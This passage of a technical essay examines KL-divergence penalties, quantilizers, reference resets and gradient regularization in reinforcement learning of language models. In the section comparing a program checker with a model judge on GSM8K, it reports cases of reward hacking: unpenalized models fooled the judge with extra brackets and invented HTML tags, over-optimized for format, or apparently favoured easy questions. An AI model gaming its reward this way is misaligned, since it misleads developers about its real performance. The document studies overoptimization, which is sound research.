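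The general guarantee for χPO is that the trained policy comes close to any policy whose answers the data cover well, while direct preference optimization needs the data to cover every policy that training might consider. *SquareχPO* (2025), which extends χPO to private and corrupted preference data, attributes the difference to the pessimism that the added π/π0 term introduces. The bound Huang and colleagues prove contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of true rewards. If R is 5, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting a real model's error.

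### Quantilizers

A designer can also cap the ratio π/π0 directly. Jessica Taylor proposed this in a paper described in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's answers by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as probable, so for any harm that is never negative,

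expected harm under π ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under π0.

A quantilizer with q at 0.1 raises expected harm to at most ten times its level under the reference policy, whatever the proxy gets wrong. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.3 nats. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most one in 100,000, whereas another policy at the same KL divergence could raise it to 20%. However, the quantilizer earns less proxy reward than the best policy within 2.3 nats. If the scores are normally distributed, it averages 1.75 standard deviations above the reference mean, compared with 2.15 for that policy.

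Best-of-n provides the same kind of protection, because it makes no answer more than n times as probable as it is under the reference policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such cap unless the reward is bounded, and even then the cap grows exponentially with 1/β. This is another reason not to compare the two methods by KL divergence alone.

According to a forum discussion, *explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best choice when the designer knows only that the reference policy's expected loss is bounded. *When to use quantilization* notes that this result covers hidden effects that can only make things worse. It suggests that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures but should not forget the mistakes she often makes herself.

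The cap applies to each choice. If an agent picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become 10 billion times as probable, so the designer needs to apply the cap to the whole sequence. Drawing and ranking enough whole sequences takes a lot of computation when q is small, and according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, training a quantilizer is an open problem. A quantilizer may also fail to improve average quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting only answers above a high threshold leaves average quality unchanged in the limit as the threshold rises.

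### Comparing the measures

The table applies the measures to the earlier examples. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers.

| Change | KL (nats) | Total variation | Chi-squared | Largest ratio π/π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting, from 50% to 70% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| Harm, from one in a million to one in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Harm, from one in a million to one in 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
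| Harm, from one in a million to one in two | 6.2 | 0.50 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

KL divergence is the same for the new greeting as for the harm with a 1 in 100 chance. Total variation is worse because it is 20 times as large for the greeting as for the harm. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. Chi-squared divergence and the largest probability ratio are both clearly higher for the rare harm.

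The measures in the table depend only on probabilities, so they would flag an unusual good answer as clearly as an unusual bad one. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can solve it at most once in 1,000.

KL divergence is also easier to estimate than chi-squared divergence. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, while the ratio itself is a product and can become very large. If each of 500 tokens is just 2% more probable than before, the answer's log-ratio is 9.9, but its ratio is about 20,000. A few such answers can dominate an estimate of chi-squared divergence, and an estimate from a sample that misses them will be far too low. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the usual penalty is easy to calculate, whereas for tasks with many steps their own method has to train an extra network to estimate the divergence.

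The optimal policy under a KL penalty also has a simple formula. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can give some answers zero probability, which breaks the derivation of direct preference optimization. Huang and colleagues fix this in their method, χPO, by adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty. When the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the KL penalty already lets true quality rise with the proxy.

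A designer who can name and recognize a harm can count how often it occurs instead of relying on any of these distances. If none of 300 sampled answers is harmful, she can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless answers, so for the rarest harms a cap on the ratio may be more practical than a test.

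## Training with a weaker penalty, none, or a moving reference

The best β has one part that corrects for errors in the reward and another that accounts for the harm from drift. When a program can check the answers, the reward has few errors, so the best β should fall almost to zero if it mainly corrects for errors and stay about the same if it mainly reflects drift. Since 2025, several teams have trained models on such problems with a weaker penalty or none, and their results are a rough test of which part is larger.

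In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems with known answers and a program scores each attempt, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, as in RLHF, but without a reward model to predict what people would prefer.

### Dropping the penalty

This kind of training originally kept the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, adds β times the KL divergence to the loss. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left the penalty out when training Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, using proximal policy optimization and a reward of 1 or 0.

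They also tested the 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the reward and in the loss. Training without either gave the best average score on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of difficult science questions. They published this comparison only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Their explanation is that the penalty slows training, uses computation and adds a setting to tune.

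The 32-billion-parameter model solved 48.1% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A DeepSeek model trained from the same starting point solved 47.0% after about ten times as many training steps. The two projects also used different algorithms and reward functions, so the missing penalty may not explain the difference.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave another reason for removing the penalty. They argue that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from its starting point, but a model that learns to reason at length moves far from it anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. This shows that the penalty would get in the way, but it doesn't show that the movement is harmless. With their method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50% on AIME, compared with 30% using standard group relative policy optimization. They list the gain from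 each of five other changes, but not from removing the penalty.

A model that goes from always wrong to always right gains 1 in expected reward. At β = 0.05, that gain offsets the penalty for at most 20 nats of divergence from the reference policy. Over an answer of 10,000 tokens, that is only 0.002 nats per token, and Yu and colleagues allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens. A coefficient that suits short chat replies may therefore leave little room to learn a new way of reasoning.

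Some evidence suggests that the unpenalized models kept their general knowledge. After training on only mathematics and reasoning, the larger model from Hu and colleagues scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, up from 83.3%. On a harder version of the test, its score rose from 55.1% to 74.4%. But both teams started from pretrained models that had not yet learned to hold a conversation or follow a house style. These models had fewer learned behaviors to lose than a finished assistant, so drifting from them probably did little harm.

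Other settings also limited the drift. Both teams used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which keeps each update small. Proximal policy optimization clips its updates. Once a token has become 20% more probable than it was under the policy that generated the batch, raising its probability further on that batch no longer improves the training objective. Yu and colleagues raised this limit to 28% because the usual limit kept rare tokens from becoming much more probable and the model's answers to a prompt were becoming nearly identical.

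Clipping limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far it can drift in total. For example, 28 successive increases of 28% make a token 1,000 times as probable. Clipping had almost no effect for Hu and colleagues because they made one update per batch, so the policy had not yet moved when they applied it. Their runs stayed stable mainly because they took small steps, and only about 1,200 of them for the larger model.

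### The same problems with a program and with a judge

A better test keeps the task fixed and changes only the accuracy of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters graded the answer from 1 to 5, with the correct solution in front of it. The table gives accuracy on new problems, as checked by the program:

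| Model and source of the reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty lowered accuracy or left it about the same when the program supplied the reward, but it prevented a collapse in the larger model when the judge did. Without the penalty, that model ended up far worse than before training. Unpenalized models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Both versions used the same problems and starting models, so the penalty must have helped by limiting how much the models exploited a faulty reward.

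The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. For the smaller model, the gap between 20.7% and 24.2% is within the variation between random seeds, so the evidence comes mostly from the larger model's collapse. The team also took β from their RLHF experiments without tuning it. A smaller coefficient might not have reduced performance when the program was the checker, and we can't tell from these results whether the best β is zero or 0.005. Shah and colleagues also found that math performance rose as they lowered β from 1 to 0.05 with a program as the checker.

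A program can also reward the wrong thing. In the GSM8K experiment, a correct answer earned up to 2 points and the right format earned up to 3, so a correctly formatted wrong answer could earn more than half of the maximum. Without regularization, the smaller model was optimized too much for format, which hurt its accuracy. Its accuracy was even lower with the KL penalty.

In a run on harder mathematics problems, Ackermann and colleagues divided the test questions into five groups by the starting model's accuracy. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of unpenalized training, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. They interpret this as a subtler form of gaming, in which the model concentrates on easy questions to raise its reward. But accuracy also fell in the three middle groups, including a drop from 76.2% to 73.9% in the second-easiest.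 Ordinary damage from continued training could produce the same pattern, in which case the declines would come from drift away from the starting model rather than an error in the reward.

### Different strengths for different tasks

If reward error determines most of β, a developer who trains one model on many tasks should use a weaker penalty where the scores are more reliable. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which different domains benefit from different strengths of KL regularization, and a weak penalty or none can improve results in domains such as mathematics. The report gives no coefficients or comparison scores, and does not say which domains need the strongest penalty.

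As expected, the rewards in that run differed by task. Reasoning and agent tasks used rules that check the outcome, while general requests used a language model that graded each answer against criteria written for the prompt. Mathematics may need a weaker penalty for another reason. The evidence on forgetting showed that a penalty limits accuracy most on problems the reference policy rarely solves, and a company training a reasoning model particularly wants progress on those.

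DeepSeek trained on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, partly to avoid the forgetting that can occur when a model learns them one after another. This also protected against drift, because a model that keeps practicing its other skills can retain them with a smaller β.

DeepSeek also changed how it estimates the penalty. The usual K3 estimate, when used in the loss, gives a very large gradient weight to sampled tokens that have become much rarer than under the reference policy. A token that is now 1,000 times rarer gets a weight of 999. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability under the policy that sampled it. If those two probabilities are equal, direct calculation gives a weight of log 1,000, or about 6.9. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the original estimate could destabilize training. Some developers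 may therefore have found that removing the penalty helped because it was badly estimated.

### Training with tools

Lambert reports that regularization has returned as developers train models to use tools over many steps. The new methods limit how far the model moves from the policy that generated its training data, rather than from the original reference policy. The policy that generated the data may be only a few updates old.

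In large training runs, the policy that generates the text differs from the policy being trained for two reasons. Generating a long sequence of tool calls takes time, and the model may have changed by the time the sequence is complete. The generation software also computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. The training algorithm then learns from answers that the current model might hardly ever give. This makes its updates unreliable even if the reward is exact and no skill is at risk, so neither part of the formula for β covers the problem.

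Lambert gives an example from TMax, a 2026 recipe he helped develop for training agents to work in a computer terminal. Training was stable when the agent took fewer than 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10. A small KL penalty towards the reference policy made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. He adds that GLM-5, a 2026 model, was trained without the penalty to speed up improvement.

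Lambert writes that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, but Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that kept the penalty.

The replacement methods discard unreliable data instead of penalizing distance from the reference policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* ignores an answer if it scored below average for its prompt and its tokens have, on average, become much less probable since the model generated it. Divergence proximal policy optimization drops individual tokens based on total variation, which measures the absolute change in probability. A token that goes from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 has become ten times as probable, but its probability has changed by only 0.00009. Ignoring such small changes is useful here because the purpose is to keep a few very rare tokens from dominating an update, but it would be dangerous in a measure of rare harms.

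A penalty towards the original model can still stabilize this sort of training. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, using answers from older copies of the model. Several runs were unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of only 0.005 steadied them when the team implemented the penalty in either of the two stable ways. So a developer may keep a small β to stabilize training, even if she trusts the reward and isn't worried about forgetting.

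### Moving the reference policy

Developers can also keep β and move the reference policy. In a reference reset, they replace π0 with a copy of the current model partway through training and measure KL divergence from that copy. Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2025, under the name ProRL, for long runs with verifiable rewards. A later edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that divergence from a fixed reference builds up over a few hundred steps until the penalty outweighs the reward and learning stalls. A reset removes the accumulated penalty. ProRL also clears the optimizer's memory of earlier updates.

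*Scaling Up RL* (2025) used resets when training ran into problems. When one run was extended with unchanged settings, the score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. In other cases, progress stopped and KL divergence suddenly jumped. The researchers reset both the reference policy and the optimizer, and training could then continue. Resetting at such a moment is risky because the drifted model becomes the new reference unless the developers first return to an earlier copy.

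The formula for the optimal policy shows what resets do to the price of divergence. Each round multiplies the probabilities of the current reference policy by exp(r/β). After k rounds that each reach their optimum,

π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β)

where π0 is still the original model. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, this is the policy that a single run would reach with a coefficient of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 are equivalent in theory to one run at 0.06.

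A KL budget changes even more. Suppose that the original model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that β is 1. By the formulas for normal rewards, every round raises the average score by 1 and ends 0.5 nats from its own reference policy. But the gains add up, and divergence from the original grows with the square of the total gain:

| Rounds completed | Nats from the latest reference | Sum over all rounds | Nats from the original model |
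|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50.0 |

A developer who watched only the measured divergence would see it return to zero at each reset and never exceed half a nat. Adding up the rounds would still understate the drift, giving 5 nats after ten rounds when the true divergence from the original model is 50. If skills fell by 0.02 for each nat of that divergence, the loss would be 1.0, but the sum would predict only 0.1. To track drift, she has to keep the original model and measure the divergence from it separately.

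With verifiable rewards, the optimal policy moves only a limited distance from the original model, even over many resets of the reference. If the original model solves a problem 10% of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is 2.3 nats away, and the optimal policy approaches that distance with each round. A real training run can move further because the policy can also change in ways that the reward ignores, and after a reset the penalty no longer discourages those changes.

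On this theory, resets are only a roundabout way of lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues ran the summarization experiment described earlier on four models, usually resetting the reference every 200 steps. The win rates, as judged by a gold reward model, contradict the theory:

| Model | Fixed reference, tuned β | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
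| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four cases and made no real difference in the fourth. For the smaller Pythia model, the team also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/2, β/3 and so on at the points where they would have reset it. This worked better than a fixed β but not as well as resets. When they compared five rounds at β = 0.3 with a single run at β = 0.06, the proxy rewards were similar, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

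Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead training to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. The policy reaches these regions late in each round, after the reward has risen quickly and leveled off, and the next round starts from there. Longer rounds worked better but needed many more steps.

### Penalizing steepness instead of distance

If flat regions explain the benefit of resets, a developer could aim for them directly. Ackermann and colleagues do so with gradient regularization, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the steepness of the expected reward:

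E[r(y)] − γ·‖∇E[r(y)]‖²

The gradient ∇ measures how the expected reward changes with each of the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In each update, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again from the same answers. The difference between the two gradients is used to change the parameters in a way that makes the reward less steep. In one experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

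The theory behind gradient regularization assumes that similar answers have similar true quality. If two answers are close enough that their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model scores them 2 apart, it must be wrong about the gap. The paper proves that such pairs raise the reward model's prediction loss and that they are rarer at flat maxima. However, the proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, and text is discrete. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The reward model can also be wrong across a flat region, and gradient regularization might then draw the policy towards it.

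Gradient regularization nevertheless beat the KL penalty in most of the team's comparisons. In the earlier test on general instructions, it reached win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, between 1.6 and 6.4 points above the KL penalty. On GSM8K, when a program checked the answers, it raised accuracy to 56.2% for the smaller model and 75.7% for the larger one, above both the penalized and unpenalized runs. With the judge, accuracy was 41.0% and 67.8%. Gradient regularization did slightly worse than resets when the reward model was most accurate.

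These results weaken the case for treating KL divergence as the real cost of a strong incentive when the main problem is a faulty reward, because a method that does not penalize distance from the reference policy corrected the fault better. They do not address the cost of drift, since the experiments measured performance on the rewarded task and not what the models had forgotten elsewhere. Most of the work on dropping the penalty has the same gap. Yu and colleagues report mathematics scores, and DeepSeek gives no scores with its remarks on KL strength. The comparison by Chen and colleagues described earlier provides more direct evidence, and there a β of 0.05 usually made little difference to forgetting.

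Some researchers no longer penalize KL divergence but still measure it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's regret-based method uses the divergence from the reference policy to help decide how large an error in the scores the model should guard against.
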